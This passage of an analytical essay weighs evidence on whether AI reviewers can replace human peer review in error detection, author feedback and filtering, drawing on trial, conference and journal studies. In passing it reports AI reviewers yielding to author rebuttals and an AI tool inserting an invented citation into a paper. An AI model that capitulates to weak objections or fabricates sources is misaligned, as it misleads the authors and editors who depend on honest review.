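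A panel is a fairer comparison than a single reviewer. If three reviewers each find 27% of the errors independently, together they find about 61%, though reviewers probably tend to miss the same errors, which would make the real figure lower. Either way, one run of the best model finds more errors than the panel.

The false-alarm rate is less impressive. In control papers that nobody had altered, the models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases. GeekWeek does not specify whether a case is a whole paper or one of the 14 errors on the answer key. If it is one of the 14 errors, a sound paper would receive about two to four mistaken criticisms. If it is a whole paper, an editor who rejected every paper with an alarm could lose more sound papers than unsound ones. For example, if a journal received 1,000 papers and 100 had a serious error, a checker that caught 96 of those and faulted 14% of the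 other 900 would raise 222 alarms, of which 126 would be false. At 29%, 261 of 357 alarms would be false.

Some of these alarms may have been justified, since published papers do sometimes draw conclusions that go further than their results. That was the most common fault the models reported in unaltered papers from leading journals, including *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

The *BMJ* trial included no unaltered papers, so it gives no human false-alarm rate to compare with the models'. Human reviewers do raise false alarms. Even the top-rated reviewers did so in the study by Kim and colleagues, and *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* mentions reviewers who suggest inappropriate revisions.

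### Was the comparison fair?

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison was somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The *BMJ* reviewers had the journal's standard guidance, and nobody told them to list every error. Schroter and colleagues suggested in 2004 that some reviewers might have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper. The reviewers were also unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study, which may have reduced their effort. But some found the published originals, realised the errors were deliberate, and looked harder.

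Stopping early can't explain all the missed errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had apparently found nothing bad enough to make them stop, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who recommended it. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation. People do find more errors when they know what to look for. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) trained early-career researchers to use a checking tool for trial reports, and these researchers were more likely than the journals' usual reviewers to detect inadequate reporting. If the *BMJ* reviewers had worked through a list of common errors, they would probably have scored well above 27%, though it's hard to believe they would have reached 96%.

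How much this matters depends on what the editor needs. One fatal error is enough for an editor who only has to decide whether to publish. On the second *BMJ* paper, 76% of untrained reviewers and up to 92% of trained ones recommended rejection, which Schroter and colleagues considered the most appropriate answer. The human reviewers were therefore much better at reaching the right verdict than at listing the reasons for it. But if reviewers name only one error, the authors can fix it and send the paper to another journal with the other errors intact.

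The human reviews are also old, dating from before November 2003, when the *BMJ* accepted the first report of the trial. Researchers have since revised CONSORT, the main standard for reporting randomised trials, in 2010 and 2025, and the models had the benefit of the newer guidance. However, the experimenters chose faults they already regarded as errors, so reviewers at the time didn't need later standards to recognise them. Today's reviewers may be more familiar with such errors, but only a new trial with human reviewers could show how much more.

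A more serious worry is that the models may have seen the answers. Schroter and colleagues put the test papers on the *BMJ*'s website in 2004, with descriptions of the planted errors, and either could easily have ended up in the training data. Rust's team therefore planted the same 14 types of error in papers based on 58 trials published in 2026. Most of the trials had appeared after the models' training ended, and the models had no internet access during the test. The best score rose to 99%, so memory of the old papers can't be the main explanation. A model might still have learned the list of error types, as a human statistician might.

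### Errors that nobody planted

Li's objection that such tests are unlike ordinary reviewing still applies to the second set of papers. Clinical trial reports follow a strict template, so departures are easy to spot. A planted error is also one that somebody thought of in advance and can describe in a line on an answer key.

Models have done much worse on other tests. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a collection of 83 published papers from ten fields, containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The errors included duplicated figures and mathematical mistakes. No model available in 2025 found more than about 21% of them.

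In *SciReview*, a more recent benchmark, experts inserted plausible conceptual errors into research texts and excluded any that a reader could catch by looking up a fact. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom found all the errors in a text. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) also report that AI reviewers missed flaws in papers' logic.

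All three tests used models older than Claude Opus 5.5, and the best current systems would probably do better. The gap between 21% and 96% therefore reflects differences in both the models and the errors. Testing Opus 5.5 on the 91 natural errors would help to separate the two.

AI checkers have found naturally occurring errors that referees let through. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker that searched for objective mistakes in papers from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences and the journal *TMLR*. The checker proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. But this kind of search cannot measure recall, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain.

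Comparisons on ordinary submissions have no answer key either, and their results conflict. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had an editor rate reviews of five papers submitted to the *BMJ*. For identifying strengths and weaknesses, the AI reviews averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the human ones 2.70. These are preliminary results from older models. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) cite a comparison on 119 articles from *BMJ Open* in which the human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's.

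### What a manuscript cannot reveal

Suppose two teams submit identical manuscripts about how fast a glue weakens. One team measured its numbers, and the other invented the same numbers, with a realistic amount of scatter. A reviewer who has only the manuscripts can't tell which team was dishonest, and neither could a more intelligent reviewer, because the difference between the teams isn't in the text.

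Honest mistakes can be just as invisible. If a laboratory's humidity sensor read ten points too high, every calculation in the paper could be right and the conclusion still wrong. Conversely, Gomenyuk points out that an error in an article doesn't prove the study behind it was fundamentally flawed.

Peer review has failed to stop some famous frauds. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* cites two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk, published in *Science*, as an example of how poorly review detects fabrication. Human specialists sometimes know things that a manuscript leaves out, such as that a laboratory doesn't own the machine it claims to have used. But a competent fabricator can usually deceive a human reviewer as well as an AI one, so fraud is a weak reason to prefer human reviewers and a better reason to check more than the manuscript.

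Careless fraud is easier to catch because it leaves traces such as copied images or impossible averages. In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes (2025) expect a comprehensive audit of the literature to uncover some outright fraud and a much larger number of ordinary errors.

Invented references are simple to check for, though they often look correct, with real researchers' names and plausible dates. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that an AI tool had added one to his own paper, where it passed several layers of review before an editor noticed it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. His team then checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers against four databases and found 4,046 that appeared in none of the databases, spread over 2,810 papers, as reported in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated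 citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Any journal could run this check before publication, and it requires no judgement about the science.

Other, deeper checks need more material. Statcheck, a program that looks for inconsistent p-values, works only when authors report their statistics in a particular format, according to *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*. A reviewer who has the authors' code can also run the analysis. In a 12-week experiment in which 936 AI agents carried out their own studies, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when reading only the text, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*.

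If it also has the data, an AI system can rebuild a paper's figures and trace any discrepancy to its cause, such as observations that the authors dropped without saying so. In *The Coming Replication Revolution*, Pielke argues that this has made independent checking far cheaper, but he still wants a human expert to evaluate the result.

He also describes a case in which precision is hard to judge. An anonymous auditor used AI to examine 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality feature in arguments for a wealth tax. The auditor listed 147 serious problems, classing 94 as contested choices and 53 as defects, but found nothing that overturned a paper's core result. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". Economists would disagree about whether the 94 contested choices are errors, and the auditor did not publish the underlying code or data.

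Even a successful rerun shows only that the results follow from the data file, which could itself be fabricated. To catch that, someone has to inspect the instrument logs or patient records, or repeat the experiment. Mathematics is the exception, because the proof is all the evidence. OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and formalised some of the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, so referees don't have to check those proofs for gaps.

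### How far this supports replacement

If we consider only quality control, there is a strong case for using AI instead of human readers to find methodological errors in clinical trials. If a model finds 96% of the errors and a human reviewer would find 27% of the rest, the reviewer would spend two hours raising the total to about 97%. That time would be better spent checking the model's criticisms, since confirming that a specific criticism is mistaken usually takes less work than searching a paper for errors. A journal that did this would still need human experts, but fewer of them.

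The case is weaker in other fields, where nobody has shown that AI reviewers find most natural errors. A journal in those fields could improve its quality control by adding an AI reviewer, but removing the human reviewers might make it worse, given the criticisms that the all-AI panel lost in Kim and colleagues' simulation. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, propose a similarly limited role, in which language models check manuscripts for critical problems rather than write full reviews.

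Rust says he no longer intends to review papers without AI, and that relying on humans alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. He wants human reviewers to focus on a paper's novelty and wider context, which quality control doesn't cover.

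## Feedback: helping authors improve a paper

On the feedback account, a review succeeds if it improves the paper or the authors' next one. Finding errors is part of this, but authors also need to know which problems matter most and what to do about them. For example, the suggestion that the glue team test other adhesives doesn't point to an error.

### A better report is not yet a better paper

A reviewer's comment improves a paper only if the authors read it, believe it, find a way to act on it and make a change that helps. Any of these steps can fail. Suppose one reviewer sends the glue team 30 accurate comments, and another sends a single paragraph asking at what humidity the glue becomes unsafe. The second report could improve the paper more, even though someone comparing the two would probably prefer the first. If the team responds to the 30 comments by adding 30 caveats, the paper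 becomes longer and harder to read, whereas answering the second reviewer's question would give engineers a number they could use.

A direct test would randomly assign authors to receive human or AI reports, let them revise, and have experts compare the revised papers without knowing which kind of report each author had received. Testing the effect on the authors' next papers would take years longer. The studies below ran neither test, and instead had judges compare the reports or asked authors whether they had used the comments.

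### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

In October 2026 King and Worthington compared AI reviews with an unusually good set of human ones. Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, where they work, runs rapidPeer, a service that reviews university researchers' drafts before submission to a journal. Experts in the field choose each reviewer from another institution. The service pays reviewers well and tells them that a good review will probably lead to more paid work. It asks them to read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half, and concentrate on helping the author revise rather than on whether the paper suits a particular journal.

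Of the 74 authors who answered a survey a week after receiving one of these reviews, 88% rated its quality as high or very high. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen, which is a much higher standard than matching the median reviewer at a large conference.

The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews, with ten papers reviewed twice. The papers included statistical studies, mathematical models and purely qualitative research. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had no tools and received only the anonymised manuscript and the guidelines that rapidPeer gives its reviewers. In the tuned condition, it followed instructions written for an AI agent and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote those instructions before any judging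 began and did not include the judging criteria in them.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, from a different company. It first identified the topics a review of each paper should cover, so that reviews of a paper without figures wouldn't be judged on comments about figures. It then compared the human and AI reviews and rated the AI review better in every pair. Times Higher Education reports that the AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed: sources, weaknesses, methods, theory, framing, communication, and figures and tables.

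To test whether the judge just preferred AI prose, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and repeated the comparison. In a second check, they compared only reviews of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both checks.

Three former editors of major journals also compared some of the pairs, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%. If the judgements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 95%, and editors with no preference would almost never produce a result this lopsided.

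King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. The scientists who rated reviews of papers from *Nature*'s journals found that all three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Opus 4.8 is newer than the models in that study and the papers came from different fields.

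King told Times Higher Education that he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does. But the study did not measure whether the papers improved once their authors revised them, or what would happen to science as a whole if journals switched to AI reviews.

### What the judges could and could not tell

Li's doubts about how closely the editors had read the papers are reasonable. An editor who only compares reports can tell which is clearer and more specific, but not whether a report's main criticism is about something central to the paper. The separate check for incorrect claims partly addresses this objection, because it would catch a reviewer who misdescribed the manuscript, but it doesn't show that the correct claims were important.

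Scoring reviews topic by topic may also have favoured the AI. A review that spent two pages on the one assumption on which the glue paper's conclusion depends would do badly on most of the seven topics, though the authors might learn more from it than from a few sentences on each. This is only partly unfair to the human reviewers, since rapidPeer had asked them to be comprehensive. GPT-5.5 also made an overall comparison that didn't depend on the list of topics, and the AI reviews won that too.

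More importantly, the authors had praised the human reviews but didn't judge the AI reviews. GPT-5.5 and the former editors did that, so the study doesn't show which report the authors would have found more helpful. All the papers also came from one service run by a social science institute. Turner is broadly persuaded, but he dislikes the word "dominate" in the paper's title. He thinks the results make his earlier proposal look too conservative. In March 2026, he and two colleagues had suggested that AI should check quality and consistency while humans judged novelty and feasibility.

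### What authors thought at AAAI-26

At AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers in full review received an AI review as well as human ones. The organisers, Biswas and colleagues, sent authors and committee members a questionnaire asking how much they agreed with statements about individual reviews of both kinds, on a scale from -2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses, 3,075 of them from authors.

Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The table lists five of those six, followed by the three on which human reviews did better.

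| Criterion | Difference in average rating | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 | AI |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 | AI |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 | AI |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 | AI |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 | AI |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 | Humans |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | 0.22 | Humans |
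| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 | Humans |

Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. In written comments, people most often praised the reviews for turning criticisms into specific revisions.

The most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. People also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow grasp of the research area. One author, who was otherwise impressed, wrote that the review tended to be an exhaustive checklist that did not indicate which issues most affected the paper's contribution.

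A test with planted faults gives some support to this complaint. Biswas and colleagues used a language model to create 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one fault. Their system found 64% of the faults, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It found 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, such as a misleading account of how the work compares with earlier research. The stage that focused on significance had detected 53% of the significance faults, so some were left out of the final review and authors could not have acted on them.

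The survey has some weaknesses. People chose whether to respond, and only 575 of the authors' responses concerned AI reviews, covering at most one paper in 40. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, so authors had less reason to resent them than a human review that recommended rejection. The organisers sent the questionnaires with the phase-one decisions or at the start of the reply period, so most answers probably reflect how useful the comments looked before anyone had revised a paper.

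The responses don't suggest that the AI reviews made the human ones redundant. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. But 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Authors were almost evenly divided on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had missed.

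### Why comparisons at three journals and publishers disagree

Comparisons of AI and human reviews at different journals have reached different results, so neither kind is consistently better. In the *BMJ Open* comparison mentioned earlier, human reviewers did better than ChatGPT. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok concluded from it that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

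Editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews to human ones. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 human reviews with 41 generated by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, using 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted and half rejected. Two researchers rewrote all 118 reviews in the same format and removed features typical of AI, such as numbered lists within lists. Two editors who didn't know where the reviews had come from then scored each one from 0 to 2 on seven qualities.

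The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The largest gaps were in balance and precision, with no clear difference in politeness. The researchers count five of the seven differences as significant, although by their own figures a sixth, comprehension of the manuscript, also meets the same threshold. Most of the AI reviews scored close to the maximum, and a scale with only three steps can't distinguish a competent review from a brilliant one. The researchers also admit that the editors may still have recognised some of the AI reviews.

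Authors who used Review Commons preferred human reviews to AI reviews. This service, run by the European life sciences organisation EMBO, reviews preprints without deciding whether to publish them. For *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) gave authors an AI review of a paper that human reviewers had already assessed. The AI review came from qed, a program that breaks a paper into its main claims and looks for gaps in the support for each. In the 109 sets of ratings, human reviews scored higher for being critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and based on evidence, and about the same for clarity and politeness. Mastboim and Rechavi founded qed, so a conflict of interest can hardly explain its lower scores.

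| Study | AI reviewer | Human comparator | Judges | Did judges know? | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | One paid expert | GPT-5.5 and three former editors | No | AI |
| Biswas and colleagues | Pipeline built on GPT-5 | Individual conference reviewers | Authors and committee members | Yes | AI on six of nine criteria |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Individual journal reviewers | Two editors | No | AI on most criteria |
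| Lemberger and colleagues | qed, version 1.0 | Usually three reviews combined | Authors | Yes | Humans on five of seven criteria |

The choice of human reviews for comparison may explain much of the disagreement. Lemberger and colleagues compared qed's AI review with all the human reviewers' reports combined, usually three, rather than with a single reviewer's report.

The results also depend on who judges the reviews, though not in the way Li suggests. He concludes that human reviews generally win when researchers ask authors or reviewers to judge instead of an AI. The Review Commons result fits that conclusion, but in the far larger AAAI-26 survey, authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria, and by a wider margin than committee members did. Whether the judges knew which reviews came from AI doesn't fully explain the results either. The AI reviews won both blinded comparisons, but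 the two unblinded surveys had opposite results.

A better explanation is that the fields differ. A typical AI paper contains much of what a reviewer needs, including the equations, the algorithm and the tables of results, and the AAAI system could test some of it by running code. Reviewers in cell biology rely more on practical experience, such as knowing that a particular antibody often gives misleading results. Researchers don't always write this knowledge down, so it may be missing from a model's training data.

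The judges also scored different things. Lemberger and colleagues asked whether a review was insightful, meaning it showed a deep understanding of the research's goals and relevance. The cardiology editors scored conclusiveness, or how clearly a review stated its recommendation, which a review can do without being insightful.

The models also differ. Newer versions of qed have appeared since the survey, and Opus 4.8 is older than the Opus 5.5 that did so well at finding planted errors in clinical trials. Newer models may account for some of the AI's better results, but measuring how much would require repeating one of these comparisons with the same papers and judges.

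### From comments to revisions

The closest evidence to a test of whether AI comments improve papers comes from two small computer science meetings. Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, added a labelled ChatGPT review to the human reviews at LifeCLEF 2025, which centres on competitions, and at CVWW 2026, a computer vision workshop. They received 56 usable author responses covering 40 papers. Of the respondents, 82.1% said they had used at least some of the AI feedback in the final version, and more than half trusted the AI review less than the human ones.

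It makes sense that people used comments they didn't fully trust, because an author can check a suggestion before adopting it. But "at least some" could mean anything from a corrected typo to a new experiment. Authors reported their own behaviour, and nobody compared the papers before and after. About two thirds of the people invited did not respond.

Many complaints were about the standard ChatGPT applied. At LifeCLEF, its reviews held short reports on competition entries to the standard of full journal articles, with requests for more experiments and more novelty. One team said their review included a question about why they hadn't run a test with certain data, although their paper explained that the data weren't available. A CVWW paper received two accepts and a weak accept from human reviewers, but the equivalent of a weak reject from ChatGPT. The author said ChatGPT's review greatly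 exaggerated limitations that the paper openly discussed.

Some of this severity came from the instructions. In early tests for LifeCLEF, Leblanc and Picek found ChatGPT's reviews too positive, so they told it to act more like "Reviewer 2", academic slang for an unreasonably harsh reviewer. Several authors then found the reviews too strict. If one added sentence can change a review from flattering to hostile, authors can learn little from the review's tone about how serious their paper's problems are.

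### When authors have to answer every point

In all of these studies, authors could ignore the AI's comments. Journals normally require a reply to every comment, which creates the workload that worries Li. If a 30-point AI review contains 20 trivial points and each takes 15 minutes to answer, the authors spend five hours on things that don't matter, or 15 hours if they receive three such reviews. Some authors would also make unnecessary changes to avoid an argument, which could make the paper worse.

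Li acknowledges that his position has a weakness, because authors may simply prefer whichever review asks them to do less. He still thinks a long review that misses the central scientific issues is far worse than a short one that finds them. He also thinks people's feelings matter in peer review as much as the science does, and he expects authors to despair when they have to answer a machine's list point by point.

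But this objection is to a rule that editors can change. An editor could mark the AI comments that need an answer, or let authors skip any they consider trivial. Biswas and colleagues believe that tighter length limits would easily solve the problem of long reviews. They are less confident about ranking issues by importance, which they describe as an area of ongoing research. A system that can't rank comments by importance may cut the wrong ones to meet a length limit.

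Li is less worried about AI reviews that authors can treat as an optional second opinion, which is also how many authors want to use them. When Lemberger and colleagues let 98 researchers vote for up to three uses of AI reviews, checking one's own paper before submission was the clear favorite. Few wanted a journal that relied mainly on AI reviews, even with a human editor supervising. In Leblanc and Picek's survey, 96.4% of respondents said they would consider using AI feedback before their next submission.

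ICML's organisers tried this on a large scale in January 2026. Before the submission deadline, Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within about half an hour. Reviewers and organisers never saw the feedback.

Paul Bloom, a psychologist who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, had a similar experience on his own. He gave Claude a paper he had already sent to a leading journal, and Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies. According to Turner, Bloom wished he had asked it before submitting. An author who gets such a report early can decide whether the extra studies are worth doing, and might avoid waiting months for a journal to raise the same points.

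### Does the critic have to be a peer?

Some scholars think feedback from a machine would be inadequate even if every comment were correct. Akhil Bhardwaj, who teaches management at the University of Bath, argues in Times Higher Education that peer review is a conversation within a scientific community. A peer, he writes, belongs to the same "argumentative world" as the author and understands how a paper fits into the field's current disputes. A peer also has a stake in whether the findings are true and can change their mind if the author makes a good case.

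Bhardwaj believes that authors would put less effort into persuading a bot, so their papers would improve less. He also values some of the delays that AI is supposed to remove. A reviewer may be late because they are unsure, or may refuse to accept a fashionable claim until the authors have done more work.

His argument combines several claims that need separate answers. The first is that AI reviewers don't understand a field's disputes. The complaints about shallow knowledge at AAAI-26 and misplaced standards at LifeCLEF support this claim, but the problem is a matter of degree. Human reviewers from a neighbouring field can also misjudge a paper's purpose, and a journal could instruct a model not to require novelty in competition reports.

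The claim that a reviewer needs a personal stake is weaker. Caring about the truth may make a person read more carefully, but it doesn't make a particular comment more accurate. If the glue team never calibrated its humidity sensor, it needs to know that whether or not the reviewer would be embarrassed to be wrong.

The philosopher Helen Longino gives a deeper reason to care where criticism comes from. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, which scientists may not realise they are making. In one of her examples, anthropologists who thought that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted chipped stones left by early humans as hunting tools. Others, who emphasised women's gathering, interpreted them as tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones were consistent with both interpretations.

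Even a careful scientist can't easily notice an assumption that all their colleagues share. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities, which achieve it by criticising their members' ideas from different points of view. A community needs recognised places for criticism and shared standards that critics can appeal to. Its members must change their beliefs in response to good criticism and treat qualified people as equals, so that nobody's assumptions escape scrutiny because of who they are. On this account, a peer reviewer should check data and reasoning, and also show the authors how their work looks from another point of view.

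Longino's account doesn't obviously require the critic to be human. If a language model suggests that the stones could have been digging tools, it exposes the anthropologists' assumption as well as a colleague would. Her account also requires a variety of viewpoints, which is harder for AI to provide. AI reviewers of the same paper repeat one another more than human reviewers do, even when the models come from different companies. If thousands of journals relied on the same two or three models, an assumption those models shared could go unchallenged across whole fields.

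King and Worthington also warn, in a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, that AI reviews might push papers towards the same arguments and conclusions, because language models tend towards conventional and majority views. Comparing reports one pair at a time would not reveal this problem, since every report could be excellent even if the reports as a whole were too alike. King also asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science.

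Human reviewers don't always supply the variety that Longino wants. She warned that peer review can entrench established views because it is confidential. If an editor sends a paper on human evolution to three reviewers who all believe the hunting theory, their reviews will rest on the same assumptions.

Bhardwaj's remaining claim, that peers can be persuaded, assumes that authors get a chance to persuade them, which they often don't. At AAAI-26, authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase could not reply to any of their reviews, human or AI. A journal's rejection usually ends the correspondence too. Authors and reviewers have a real discussion mostly when an editor already considers the paper promising enough to revise.

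Authors can also argue with a language model immediately, for as long as they like and without worrying about offending anyone. But the model may give in too easily, as the AI reviewers in the ICLR experiment did when they read rebuttals. Verma reports that the OpenAI models in his study strongly emphasised benevolence and tolerance of other people's views. Those qualities are welcome in an assistant, but authors sometimes need a critic who challenges bad answers.

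King makes nearly the opposite point, that reviewers, authors and editors all try not to offend one another and that AI removes this sycophancy. Both observations could be true. A human may soften the first report to avoid a quarrel, while a model may write a blunt one and back down as soon as the author objects. If the glue team replies that its sensor "worked normally", a good reviewer asks for the calibration record, but a compliant model might accept this answer and drop the point.

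Researchers could test this by giving human and AI reviewers a mixture of sound and unsound rebuttals to the same criticisms. A good reviewer would withdraw the criticism when the rebuttal was sound and keep it when it wasn't. The ICLR result suggests that some models would do badly, but there were no human reviewers for comparison. People may do badly too, by yielding to famous authors or clinging to their first opinion out of pride.

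Human reviewers can also learn from discussion with authors. A reviewer who concedes a point to the glue team may run their own next experiment differently, and will remember the argument when reviewing another paper. Even a model that responded perfectly to rebuttals would normally start its next review with no memory of the exchange. Some respondents at AAAI-26 also feared that researchers who relied on AI would lose their reviewing skills. These losses give editors a reason to keep human reviewers for papers that go through revision, where authors and reviewers exchange arguments, but a much weaker reason to find two human reviewers for every paper at a conference that rejects many papers without hearing from the authors.

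## Filtering: deciding what gets published and read

Researchers can't read everything in their field, so they rely on journals and conferences to choose for them. On the filtering account, peer review exists to make that choice. Conferences have limited slots for talks, and printed journals had limited pages. Online publication has made pages cheap, so the main limit is now readers' time.

A filter can select for soundness or for importance. A paper is sound if its evidence supports its conclusions, and important if other people have good reason to use it or build on it. The glue paper is sound but unimportant. A paper that reports a cheap cure for malaria after treating 12 patients is important if true, but not yet sound. Reviewers can judge much of a paper's soundness from the manuscript, but its importance depends on what happens after publication and may take decades to show. The glue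 paper would become important if an aircraft maker adopted the glue in 2036.

Filtering is harder to test than error detection because researchers can't insert importance into a manuscript, as they can insert errors, and count how many reviewers notice it. Citations are the usual substitute for a direct measure of importance, but they take years to accumulate and miss uses outside research. Predictions of importance can also be self-fulfilling, because a paper in a famous journal gets more readers, and therefore probably more citations, than it would have elsewhere.

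### Two committees judge the same papers

Researchers can find out much sooner whether a filter would select the same papers twice. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021. In both years, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions, picked at random, to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment as programme chairs, analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

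| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same share if both had chosen at random | about 75% | about 77% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees still disagreed about two-thirds as much as they would have if they had chosen papers at random.

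The committees agreed more often about rejected papers, but this is because they accept few papers of any kind. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 22.7% if the other had chosen at random. The improvement over chance is again about a third.

The two committees agreed least about which papers belonged in the conference's highest categories, oral presentations and "spotlights". In 2021 they recommended 29 and 25 papers for these categories, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference much more selective would make its choices more arbitrary, while making it less selective would have little effect. They found no sign that decisions had become noisier since 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

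Some of the disagreement is harmless. The organisers later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews of papers they had disagreed on. In 48% of the answers, the leaders called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and they preferred the other committee's in only 7%. If borderline decisions count as agreement, the committees disagreed on 16% of papers rather than 23%. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, or a very similar earlier paper, that the other had missed. An AI reviewer that reliably found such problems would make decisions more consistent and more accurate.

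In the 2014 test, each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, so the true share of matching acceptances could have been between about 38% and just over 60%. In 2021, some authors put more effort into answering the committee that already liked their paper, which may have made the two committees disagree more often.

To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence analysed around 6,000 review scores from 2014. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all the paper's reviewers recognised, the reviewer's general strictness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts, which measure their contributions to differences between scores, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for strictness, the shared quality accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 50%, of the variation. The other half is individual opinion,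 which may reflect different expertise as well as different tastes. In a simulation with this level of subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, committees agreed on only about 62% of their acceptances. Adding reviewers increased agreement, but each extra reviewer helped less.

An AI filter could easily be more consistent than human reviewers, because organisers can give every paper to the same model with the same instructions. But consistency is worth having only if the choices are good. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree with each other if they both accepted the papers with the most references.

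### Did the committee choose the papers that mattered?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations to the 414 papers it had accepted. The correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero (a perfect correlation would be 1). Reviewers' answers about whether each paper might have a major impact predicted citations slightly better, at 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations.

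Reviewers were better at recognising weak papers. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, quality scores correlated with citations at 0.22. Even so, one rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems. Accepted papers mostly had high scores, and correlations shrink within a narrow range, just as height barely predicts scoring among professional basketball players. So the result doesn't mean that the conference could have swapped its accepted papers for rejected ones without making its selection worse. It does suggest that reviewers' scores are a poor guide to choosing among good papers, which is most of what a highly selective journal has to do. An AI filter might not need to be very good to do better, though it could take years to show that it had.

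### When weak papers multiply

The quality of accepted papers also depends on the quality of submissions. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 2,500 are good, and its reviewers judge 70% of both good and weak papers correctly. They accept 1,750 good papers and 2,250 weak ones, so only 44% of the 4,000 accepted papers are good. If the reviewers were right 90% of the time, they would accept 2,250 good papers and 750 weak ones, and 75% of the 3,000 accepted papers would be good.

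If AI makes papers so easy to write that authors submit another 10,000 weak ones, the conference, with the same 90% accuracy, accepts 1,000 of those too, and the share of good papers falls to 56%. To bring the share back to 75% without rejecting more good papers, reviewers would have to reject about 96% of weak papers instead of 90%, while reading twice as many papers.

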